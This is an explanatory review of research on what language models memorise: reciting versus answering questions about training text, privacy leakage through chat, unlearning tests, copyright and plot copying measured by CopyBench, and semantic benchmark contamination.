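Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases. They replaced the original experiment's 64 identical copies of a biography with 64 rewordings, each checked to confirm that it kept every detail. On multiple-choice questions that included all the surrounding text, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100% with identical copies to 89% with paraphrases. When the question gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies with many copies. This advantage depended on the type of test and the size of the model, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't write out the details at all.

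Shilov and colleagues studied near-copies but measured only the probability of the original wording. Hubble fills that gap, and suggests that paraphrases can help a model less than exact copies do with reciting a text, but more with answering questions about it. If so, the office workers who each ask a chatbot to reword a description of the same confidential project would be creating the kind of training data from which a model learns facts best.

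The effect didn't extend to exam questions. Models trained on paraphrases of multiple-choice questions, together with the right answers, scored no better than chance on the originals, possibly because they had to give the letter of the correct option. To answer from memory, a model must connect the meaning of the question with a letter, and that link is far more arbitrary than the one between a person and their university. In another test, models that had memorised a puzzle in one format did worse on that puzzle in a different format than on puzzles they had never seen.

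#### Facts that the text only implies

The testers planted chats in the training data to see whether a model that memorises a conversation also learns what it reveals about the speaker. In one chat, a user writes that dancing is their "ticket to fame". A separate description of that user, which was not in the training data, calls them an amazing dancer. Given a username and ten descriptions, the model picked the right description little more often than chance, even though it had memorised the chats. When the task was to find the username that matched a description, the best model was right 34% of the time on chats that appeared 64 times in the training data.

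The gap between the two results shows how much they depend on the question asked. Someone who tried only the first version would have missed the leak, so Wei and colleagues treat all their measurements as lower bounds on what the models had memorised.

### Facts stored but out of reach

An older experiment helps explain why a model can recite a biography but fail to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pre-trained small models on biographies of invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the biographies but answered hardly any of the test questions. When each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of the test questions.

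Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is based on how a language model learns to predict each word from the text before it. If a person's employer always follows the same sentence about their degree, the model can link the employer to that sentence and ignore the name. A question that mentions only the name then lacks the clue the model learned to use. When the order of the sentences changes from one biography to the next, the name is the only reliable clue, so the model links the employer to it.

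Hubble's biographies, which all follow one template, fit this account fairly well. When the prompt contained only the name and nationality, the models were generally worse at supplying details from near the end of the biography than from near the beginning. Email addresses were an exception, and the experiment doesn't establish why.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional subjects into the training data of partly trained models. They tested each fact at three levels: in its exact wording, in a paraphrase, and in a sentence that requires combining several facts from the passage. Each time a model saw a passage, the probability of the right answers rose at all three levels, then fell until the next exposure. The exact wording gained most and the combined facts least. A recitation test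 would therefore tend to detect learning before a test of combined facts did, whereas in FictionalQA the models answered questions before they could recite. But the studies use different measures, and the probability of a sentence rises slightly long before a model can recite 50 tokens of it without a mistake.

#### Leakage through chat

These experiments mostly test models that complete text, whereas the public uses chatbots. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented biographies that included personal details, trained them to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the details in several ways. Models that recited the biographies better didn't necessarily leak more through chat. Models that were better at working with knowledge leaked details more easily in conversation, even when they were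 smaller. Some types of detail were also easier to extract than others.

A company that compared two chatbots with the prefix and suffix test could therefore rank them in the wrong order, because the one that recites less might still reveal more to strangers. Making a chatbot better at using what it has learned may also make it more likely to leak, even if the training documents stay the same.

### Invented drugs in patient records

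Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to the same secrets in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and 100 more that each ended with a made-up drug, such as "Mabsartinib". They put these 100 records into the data between 1 and 64 times, then fine-tuned two open models on the whole collection for two passes.

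For the recitation test, they gave the model a record up to the name of the drug. For the question test, they asked, for example, which medication starting with "M" a certain patient had received. In both cases they measured how probable the model considered the right answer. A model fine-tuned directly on the records would complete the recitation prompt correctly this often:

| Copies of the record | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
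|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | About 1 in 37,000 |
| 64 | 99% | 69% |

Zhao and colleagues also tried various ways to protect the records and compared the two tests across all the resulting models. The test results correlated strongly overall, at 0.84 for the Qwen models and 0.85 for the gpt-oss models, but at only 0.39 and 0.05 among the models that recited most readily. So once recitation is common, it poorly predicts how a model will respond to questions.

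That conclusion needs some caution because correlations usually shrink when a study looks at a narrower range of cases. Height, for example, predicts success in basketball less well among professionals than among the general public. Each model's score is also an average over all 100 secrets, so the figures don't show whether a model recites the same secrets it reveals in its answers.

The questions also have a weakness, because they reveal the first letter of a drug name that appears nowhere else. A model that had learned the list of invented drugs could therefore do well without having learned which patient took which. Asking about the wrong patient would help to show whether it had. If the model gives "Mabsartinib" the same probability for every patient, it has memorised the drug's name but not the private fact.

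#### Protection aimed at names and wording

Removing content by looking for particular words is hard, as some of the protections show. One filter replaced names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders, but left the invented drugs in place because a drug is not an identifier. For records that appeared 64 times in the training data, the Qwen model still gave the correct completion 94% of the time. Such a filter would also miss an unpublished idea, because an idea is not an identifier either.

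In another approach, the team had GPT-5.5 paraphrase every record while keeping the medical facts. For models trained on the paraphrases, the chance of completing the original record correctly fell to between one in a thousand and one in a billion. But these models had never seen the original wording, so the drop is only weak evidence that they hadn't learned the facts. In Hubble, rewording made it easier to obtain personal details from a name alone. Telling GPT-5.5 to replace any unusual detail with a plausible fictional one gave better protection, because that usually removed the secret from the training data.

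Training with differential privacy also worked well in practice. With ε = 8, the invented drugs were no more probable than in a model that had never seen the records, even after 64 copies. The formal guarantee can't explain this, because over 64 copies it allows the probability to grow by a factor of e⁵¹². However, differential privacy also made the model learn much less from the medical records in general.

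### Four combinations of reciting and answering

Together, the experiments provide examples of every combination of the two abilities:

| | Answers questions about the content | Doesn't answer them |
|---|---|---|
| Recites the text | Email addresses in Hubble's most repeated biographies | Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies with a single wording; the random identifiers in Hubble |
| Doesn't recite the text | FictionalQA documents after a few passes | Hubble texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training |

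Allen-Zhu and Li provide strong evidence that a model can recite a text without being able to answer questions about it, because they could switch the ability to answer on and off by changing only how the biographies were worded. The evidence that a model can answer questions about a text it can't recite is weaker, because FictionalQA's models also improved on events they had never seen, and multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones. Hubble's paraphrase experiment adds some support, since its model could supply details when given a name after training on text in which no single wording dominated. However, nobody tested whether that model could also recite some of the paraphrases.

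### Questions after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove the influence of particular texts from a model without retraining it from scratch. It is a demanding test of whether wording and content can be separated. If a method only stops the model from reciting a biography, the model may still give the person's email address when asked a question in different words.

Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on their largest model. They used each method to remove half of the biographies and book passages that had appeared 256 times in the training data, then checked whether the model still remembered the other half. A perfect method would make the model treat the removed texts as if it had never seen them and leave everything else unchanged. None of the three achieved this. All of them weakened the model's memory of the removed texts, but they also damaged its memory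 of the texts it was supposed to keep. Wei and colleagues conclude that the methods erase knowledge of a whole type of text instead of the chosen examples.

For the biographies, the model had to choose the right detail after reading all the text before it in its original wording, so the test can't show whether a reworded question would still elicit the right detail. It might, because Huang and colleagues found that unlearning methods often fail to remove even the memorised wording. However, they studied only exact recitation, so their results don't show what happens to the facts.

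Hubble contains most of what a better test would need. A tester could apply an unlearning method to the model trained on paraphrased biographies, which answers questions that give a person's name relatively well. The tester could then ask about three groups of people: those whose biographies the method should have removed, those whose biographies it should have kept, and those whose biographies were never in the data. The method has removed the facts only if the model does as badly on the first group as on the third. The questions should take several forms, including reversed ones that give an email address and ask for its owner, because Hubble's chats showed that a question in one direction can retrieve a fact when the reverse question fails.

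The tester should also repeat the questions after any later training. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes three models, with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, that had memorised email addresses from the archive of the American company Enron. Reinforcement learning on harmless factual questions, with no personal data, made the addresses easier to extract. The models never produced any decoy addresses that they hadn't seen, so they were recalling real addresses rather than just guessing more. The models had not been through unlearning, and the study counted only exact matches. But it shows that a failed extraction is weak evidence that a fact has gone, because later training on other data can make the fact extractable.

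### From small models to frontier models

Most of these models are small, and their repetition counts don't directly apply to larger ones. Hubble's largest model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. If only a text's share of the training data mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. The real number is probably lower, because larger models memorise from fewer copies, but Hubble compares only two model sizes, which is too few to estimate how much lower.

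A private detail that appears once in pre-training seems fairly safe at Hubble's scale. On the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best membership inference test scored 0.57 for biographies that appeared once and 1 for those that appeared 64 times, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens became more accurate on some planted test questions, including general-knowledge ones, after the question and answer appeared just once in its training data.

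Fine-tuning is riskier because the dataset is much smaller and the model trains on it last. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen model had a 16% chance of completing a record that appeared only once in its data. The larger gpt-oss model had almost no chance of doing so, which suggests that size alone doesn't determine the risk, although the two models also differ in design and in how the team formatted the records. If a researcher has typed an idea into a chatbot, it is therefore much riskier for the company to use the conversation in a small set of examples near the end of training than to add it to trillions of tokens of pre-training text.

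Real personal details give a rough check on results from planted ones. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) used 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the public training data of the Pythia models, and prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6%. The largest model got almost 20% of the email addresses right but only 3–5% of the phone numbers. Some of the email addresses may have been guessable, since the preceding text can contain a person's name and employer. The study tested only recitation, and it had no comparable addresses from outside the training data to show how often models guess correctly.

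Larger models are likely to answer questions even better. In FictionalQA, they learned more from the same documents, and Sander and colleagues found that skill in using knowledge mattered more for chat leakage than skill in reciting it. Frontier models are far better at using knowledge than any model in these experiments. A recitation rate measured on a small model could therefore understate how much a frontier model would reveal in conversation, even if both had memorised the same amount of text.

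## Plots and characters copied without the wording

A tester can check a planted fact with one question, but a plot consists of many events in a particular order, and a model can retell it without repeating a sentence of the book. Fiction became the first large test of this kind of copying mainly because copyright can cover a sufficiently detailed plot, so a novelist can sue over a retelling. Novels are also convenient to study because many are in the training data of large models, people have already summarised the famous ones, and their characters have distinctive names that a computer can search for.

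### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects expression but not ideas or facts. The US Copyright Act, as quoted in *Black Box Absorption* (2025), excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". But expression includes more than the exact words. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that if copyright covered only the text, a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. He also pointed out that a play can be described in more and more general terms by leaving out more of what happens. At some point, the description becomes only an idea, which anyone may use.

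In that case, the author of the play *Abie's Irish Rose* had sued over a film, *The Cohens and The Kellys*. A series of descriptions for the play might look like this:

| Description | Which works fit it |
|---|---|
| A Jewish widower's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic and introduces her to his father as Jewish. The two fathers make peace at Christmas, when they discover that the couple have twins. | The play |
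| A Jewish and an Irish father oppose their children's marriage on religious grounds, until affection for their grandchildren reconciles them. | The play |
| A Jewish and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, a grandchild is born and the fathers make peace. | The play and the film |
| Two young people from hostile families marry in secret. | The play, the film and *Romeo and Juliet* |

Hand ruled for the film company because the two works had nothing more specific in common than the third description. He didn't say exactly where protection ends, and he thought nobody ever could. The same is true of characters. If *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a close imitation of the steward Malvolio might infringe it, but another vain steward in love with his mistress wouldn't. Hand compared such bare ideas to Einstein's theory of relativity, which nobody can own. Copyright likewise doesn't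 protect the key idea of an unpublished proof, although it does protect the notes that explain it.

Judge Sidney Stein applied the distinction to ChatGPT in October 2025, when he refused OpenAI's request to dismiss a claim by a group of authors. He found that a reasonable jury could consider ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), the legal test compares only elements that copyright protects, such as plot, characters and setting, and ignores stock themes, stock characters and abstract ideas. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that an outline for a possible sequel could also infringe. Stein had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about summaries of news articles, partly because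 they repeated only facts and other unprotected elements. Whether a detailed summary infringes can therefore depend on whether the events it describes are invented or real.

The ruling left open whether the outputs were fair use, which American law allows without the author's permission. In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). By late November they had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026). A German publisher has made similar claims in Munich about a series of children's books. Its parent company, Bertelsmann, alleges that simple prompts make ChatGPT produce pictures of the books' dragon hero and recognisable content from the books (*Penguin Random House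 Verlagsgruppe Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can protect an idea itself, regardless of how it is worded. In the United States, it covers confidential information such as a formula, a method or an unpublished result if the information has economic value because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A mathematician's proof might not qualify, because many proofs have no commercial value.

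Trade secret law doesn't stop a competitor from working out a company's secret independently. A company that finds its secret in a chatbot's answer therefore has to show, as a tester does, that the model would probably not have given the answer without the source. Copyright has a similar limit, since an author who independently writes a similar story hasn't copied anything.

Tishler (2026), in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, warns companies not to count a supplier's assurance that "models don't store data" among their reasonable measures, because experiments on books contradict it. Those experiments used well-known books, which probably occur many times in training data, so they are weaker evidence about a memo that one employee uploaded once.

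### How CopyBench scores a story

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *COPYBENCH*, automated the comparison of stories. They scored events and characters because courts treat these as the substance of a story. Their test has six steps:

1. Choose 118 novels that are still under copyright and have a human-written summary in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides.
2. Have GPT-4 turn each summary into a list of about twenty key events, with about ten words for each, and a list of characters.
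3. Use each of the first five events as the opening of a story, and ask the model under test to continue it as an original story of about 500 words.
4. Cut the story into segments of 128 tokens, and have a smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, decide whether any segment contains each event on the list.
5. Search the story for the characters' names, leaving out characters whose names were in the opening.
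6. Report the share of stories that exceed a threshold of five events, and the share that exceed a threshold of three characters.

The request has three versions, two of which include an instruction to keep the story distinct from existing copyrighted novels. With five openings per novel and all three versions used for each opening, each model writes 1,770 stories.

A separate test measures literal copying. The model receives 200 words from one of 16 books, and its continuation counts as a copy if it scores above 0.8 on ROUGE-L against the book's next 50 words. The literal and event copying tests use different books, prompts and thresholds, so a higher rate of literal copying doesn't mean that a model is more likely to reproduce a book's wording than its events.

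To check the automatic scores, people read 82 of the stories and marked which events and characters they contained. The automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.76 for events and 0.94 for characters when compared with these marks. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really there) and recall (the share of real items that the scorer finds). The paper's text gives the F1 for characters as 0.96, but its results table lists that figure as the accuracy.

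Precision for events was only 0.68, lower than the F1 score suggests, so the annotators found only about two-thirds of the events that Flan-T5-XL flagged. The published figures also imply that it flagged about a tenth of the events that were absent. At that rate, a story unrelated to the novel would have about two false matches from a list of 19 events, and would exceed the threshold of five about 1% of the time if the errors were independent. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because Llama 2 7B exceeded the threshold in only 0.2% of its stories. The 82 stories also weren't typical, because the team deliberately chose about ten for each number of detected events.

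### Results from 2024

Chen and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced several times. Their main results, as percentages, were:

| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
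| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

In both Llama families, the larger model copied more on every measure and answered more questions about the books correctly. GPT-4 Turbo recited less than GPT-3.5 Turbo but copied more events and characters, so a company that measured only recitation would have seen an improvement.

The researchers also tried MemFree, the filter that stops a model from completing word sequences found in a protected text. With the filter on, Llama 3 70B's literal copying fell from 10.5% to 0.6%, but event copying went from 6.9% to 7.2% and character copying from 15.6% to 15.5%. The model could avoid the blocked sequences and still reproduce the story's events and characters.

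An instruction not to copy protected works also had little effect on Llama 3 70B, which was not trained to follow instructions. The version with that training, Llama 3 70B Instruct, copied much less, with 0.2% literal, 1.2% event and 4.2% character copying. It could still answer some questions about the books, with an F1 score of 30.2 out of 100, compared with 40.0 for the original model. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further fine-tuning can bring back the verbatim recall of books that such training suppresses.

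Post-training didn't always reduce event copying. For the open model Mixtral 8x7B, literal copying fell from 1.0% to 0.1%, but event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. That rise is about 12 stories out of 1,770, and the 15 stories based on each novel aren't independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

### What the opening gives away

An example based on *To Kill a Mockingbird* shows how much a match can depend on the prompt. The opening says that Atticus Finch, Scout's father, must defend Tom Robinson, a Black man on trial for raping a white woman. The model's story matched four events from the novel:

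| Matched event | How the model could have reached it without the novel |
|---|---|
| Atticus agrees to defend Tom | The opening already says so |
| The town's racial prejudice shows before the trial | An obvious development |
| The jury convicts Tom despite the defence | A likely outcome in a story about injustice |
| Tom is killed while trying to escape from prison | Only by a lucky guess |

CopyBench's score can include matches that are weak evidence of memorisation and miss obvious copies. It ignores characters named in the opening but not events described there, so even the first match counts, although only the last is good evidence that the model had memorised the book. With four matching events and no characters beyond those in the opening, the story falls below both thresholds, even though anyone who had read the novel would recognise it.

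Names are much better evidence. Another opening establishes only that Scout Finch narrates her childhood in Maycomb, Alabama. One story with this opening matched a single event from the novel but introduced Atticus, Jem, Dill and Tom, names a writer would be unlikely to choose together by chance. Another story with the same opening was about a nightmare and matched nothing, so the prompt doesn't force a model to retell the novel.

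The names in the opening also identify the book, so the experiment measures how often a model retells a famous novel after a strong hint, even when asked for something original. It can't show how often a model would use the same plot for a user who mentioned no book. A tester could estimate the effect of the hint by running each opening twice, once with the original names and once with new names for the people and places.

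#### Stock plots

Some events follow from a story's situation, no matter who writes it. American copyright lawyers call them *scènes à faire*, a term a judge introduced in 1942 in a dispute over scenes where a couple shelter from a storm in a church. Courts don't protect such scenes, but CopyBench counts every event on its list equally.

Language models may produce stock plots especially often. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) cites a comparison which found that plots written by models overuse certain story arcs relative to summaries of real films. A model's plot could therefore match a novel with one of those arcs even if the model was never trained on that novel.

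To test for memorisation, the tester needs to know how often a model would produce each plot event if it had not been trained on the book. The legal filter for stock elements doesn't provide this rate. A very unusual premise, for example, may be too abstract for copyright to protect but still be strong evidence that a model had learned from a particular book.

#### Books the model can't have seen

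Novels published after the model's training would provide that baseline. If their events matched in 1% of stories, those matches would be due to guesses, stock plots and the scorer's mistakes. CopyBench has no such control. Cooper and colleagues included one in their study of word-for-word extraction, using four books that came out after all the models they tested. The models reproduced only generic text, such as copyright notices, and quotations from older sources.

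The CopyBench results for Llama 2 13B Chat offer a rough substitute. Given the same openings, the model wrote fluent stories, scoring an average of 4.2 out of 5 for fluency, but exceeded the event threshold only 0.2% of the time. Guesses and stock plots were therefore rarely enough to exceed the threshold, and most of Llama 3 70B's 6.9% probably came from what it had learned about the books. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a larger model may be better at guessing how a story continues, and the chat model's training may have made it less likely to follow famous books.

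A model could also have learned a plot from CliffsNotes, reviews or an encyclopedia. This matters in a lawsuit over whether a company copied the novel itself, but less for the broader question of whether the plot came from the novel, since all of those texts take the plot from it. Results for 118 novels famous enough to have study guides are weak evidence about obscure novels, and weaker still about unpublished manuscripts.

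### Tests on newer models

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses another kind of baseline. To estimate how much overlap with copyrighted books occurs by chance, it measures the overlap in text from a small "safe" model trained on a public collection of openly licensed text. The paper's method is meant to reduce copying by combining this model with a larger one and limiting, at each step, how far the larger model's probabilities can move from the safe model's. The paper tests the method with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. The main scores measure how much of the overlap above this baseline the method removes.

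Those scores measure shared wording, and the baseline would be less reliable for plots. The safe models have only 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, so they may be worse than the large models at guessing what happens next. But their training data includes Wikipedia, which has plot summaries of many famous novels. If a safe model had learned a plot from one of those summaries, the large model's copying would look like chance.

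Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, designed a broader test based on European copyright law. Their system, PSALM, uses language models as judges to compare a text with its source. Separate judges score features such as plot, characters, scenes and narrative voice, and others check for stock elements and for exceptions such as parody and quotation. The score is closer to what a court would consider, but it depends on the model judges. Scharrenberg and Sun say legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to actual infringement.

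One study applied PSALM to Llama 3.2 models before and after fine-tuning on translated Dutch literary works from earlier periods. Before fine-tuning, the models' outputs already noticeably resembled the works in style. Some of this may be ordinary resemblance between stories, and some may come from pre-training, if the models had already seen the books in Dutch. Fine-tuning raised similarity on every feature relevant to infringement. The increase shows that training on the collection had an effect, but a model that had only learned to write in the manner of the period could also score higher on style.

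An unlearning method lowered the scores substantially but left detectable stylistic patterns. Scharrenberg and Sun also cite work by Jia and colleagues in which a model could pass an unlearning test on a set of texts and still reproduce related content, such as fan fiction based on them. Testing whether unlearning has removed a plot therefore requires asking the model for retellings as well as passages from the book.

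### Stories in another language

In the 2025 OWL study by Srivastava and colleagues, GPT-4o could often identify a book from a newly translated excerpt but could rarely fill in a missing character name. To identify the book, it must have relied on something the translation preserved, such as the events, the setting or the names.

The OWL study gave models passages to identify, whereas CopyBench has them write new stories, only in English. A tester could combine the two by translating the CopyBench openings and checking the resulting stories for events from the original books. If a model retold *To Kill a Mockingbird* in Finnish, a filter that checks for the English text would block almost none of it.

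## Solutions, methods and research ideas

Solutions to problems are the hardest kind of content to test for memorisation. A problem rules out nearly every answer, so two people who have never met can write the same solution, and so can a person and a model. A novelist, by contrast, can make almost anything happen next, so a model that repeats a novel's events in order has probably learned them from the book or a summary of it.

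### Forced steps and free choices

Suppose a mathematician's private notes contain two short proofs:

- **The sum of two odd numbers is even.** The notes write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, which gives the sum 2(a + b + 1).
- **There are ten whole numbers in a row with no prime among them.** The notes take N = 471,240, a multiple of every number from 2 to 11. Then N + 2 is divisible by 2, N + 3 by 3, and so on up to N + 11.

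A model trained on the notes later gives a stranger both proofs. The proof about odd numbers is almost no evidence of memorisation, because nearly everyone proves it that way. The proof about primes is strong evidence, because it uses the same number as the notes, 17 × 27,720. Any multiple of 27,720 would have worked, but the problem gives no reason to include the 17, and most solvers would choose 27,720 itself or 11!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 11.

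For example, suppose a model trained on the notes copies their choice of N half the time and otherwise chooses as it would have without them. Suppose also a 10% prior probability that the notes were in the training data.

| Choice of N in the notes | How often a model would choose it without the notes | Likelihood ratio of a match | Chance after a match that the notes were in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
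| 11! | 40% | 1.75 | 16% |
| 471,240 | 0.01% | About 5,000 | 99.8% |

Both choices are correct, so a scorer that checks only whether two proofs use the same method would treat them alike. The tester also has to count each choice only once. The ten numbers from 471,242 to 471,251 follow from N, so they add no further evidence.

Arbitrary details have revealed that models memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which they fix bugs in real open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass, because some tests check details that the task description leaves out. For example, even an excellent programmer would probably fail a test that requires a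 particular function name the description never mentions.

#### Shared errors

You can usually get a problem wrong in many more ways than you can get it right, so a shared mistake can be better evidence of copying than a shared success. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists shared errors among the factors American courts consider when deciding whether two works are too similar to have arisen independently.

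However, some mistakes are so tempting that many solvers make them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a failing model would choose that option 87% of the time without copying, a matching wrong answer can multiply the odds that it copied by at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15.

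*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on questions with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, random guessing would have made them agree a third of the time. They agreed much more often than that, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was also higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Testers should therefore check whether other models make the same error before treating it as a sign of copying. An error that models have no obvious reason to make independently, such as the lost exponent that turned 6⁴ into "64" in the maths problem from OLMo 2, is better evidence than a popular misconception.

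### Test questions in other words

Much of the research on memorised solutions comes from efforts to check whether models' test scores can be trusted. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If a model's training data contains the questions, its score may reflect memory instead of skill. Researchers call this contamination, and developers usually look for it by matching words. GPT-3's developers, for instance, treated a run of 13 words shared by a question and the training data as contamination.

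Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily a reworded question gets past such a filter. They had a strong language model reword each test question, and try again if the filter still flagged the result. In one school maths problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The team then fine-tuned models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals:

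| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school maths) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Even training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions worked, with the same Llama model then scoring 80.9% on the English originals. The experiment was extreme, since the models trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times over. It also used every question in each benchmark for training, so it can't separate the effect of memorising particular answers from the effect of practising that type of question.

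Yang and colleagues searched real training data for reworded test questions. They used embedding similarity to find the training texts closest to each question, then asked GPT-4 whether each text matched it. They found 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by GPT-3.5. A model trained on another model's output can therefore pick up reworded content that nobody meant to include.

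#### Searching for semantic duplicates

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched much more data. They converted 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, covering all the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 and 1% of its pre-training data. For each test question, a model judge examined the closest matches. The team counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. This definition includes paraphrases, more general problems and texts that supply the key insight.

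They found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the questions in a set from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

Many of these duplicates are probably not copies. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have done without having seen the benchmark. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, lists 36 possible cases of contamination that an exact search missed. One of the cases it classes as semantic contamination concerns the difference between direct and alternating current, a standard topic in physics textbooks. Finding an idea in a model's training data therefore shows that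 the model could have learned it there, but not that the text came from a particular researcher's notes.

#### Solutions or practice?

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested what semantic duplicates do to a model. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both. If the model had memorised particular solutions, it should have improved more on the half with duplicates. The table shows the results for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around stories:

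| Benchmark | Score before | Fine-tuned on | Score on questions with duplicates | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | 66.0% | Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Exact copies of MBPP questions produced a 14-point gap between the two halves, while semantic duplicates produced a gap of 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. On MuSR, neither produced a real gap. So the semantic duplicates mostly taught the model how to handle that kind of question, and there was little sign that it had memorised individual solutions. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered the scores. The MBPP result is weaker evidence because Olmo 3 had already trained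 on semantic duplicates of every question.

A further experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. The team estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training texts are semantic duplicates of any given question. They mixed duplicates of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples at that rate and trained three models on the mixture. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 13 to 17 points higher on the 125 questions than models trained without the duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other questions. Remembering the particular questions could therefore account for at most about 3 to 6 points of the gain.

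Comparing a model with a control model can overstate memorisation. Suppose a provider trains a model on a geometer's notes and it becomes better at that whole area of geometry. It might then find the geometer's unpublished proof more often, partly because of this general improvement and not because it stored the proof. An evaluator using a control model trained without the notes would attribute the whole increase to memorisation. A better control would be a model trained on similar notes that don't contain the key idea.

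### Changing the question

A tester who can't search the training data can use a perturbation test, which means rewording a problem or changing its numbers and checking whether accuracy falls. In the problem about ducks, Janet eats three of the 16 eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If the ducks lay 20 eggs instead, the answer is $26. A model that has only memorised "18" will get the new version wrong.

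Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One paraphrased the question, and the other described the main person or thing instead of naming it.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
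| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 on the indirect versions. On the indirect versions of law and ethics questions, it fell by 19.8 points. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that a web search had found many ethics and professional questions online, and take the drops as a sign of contamination.

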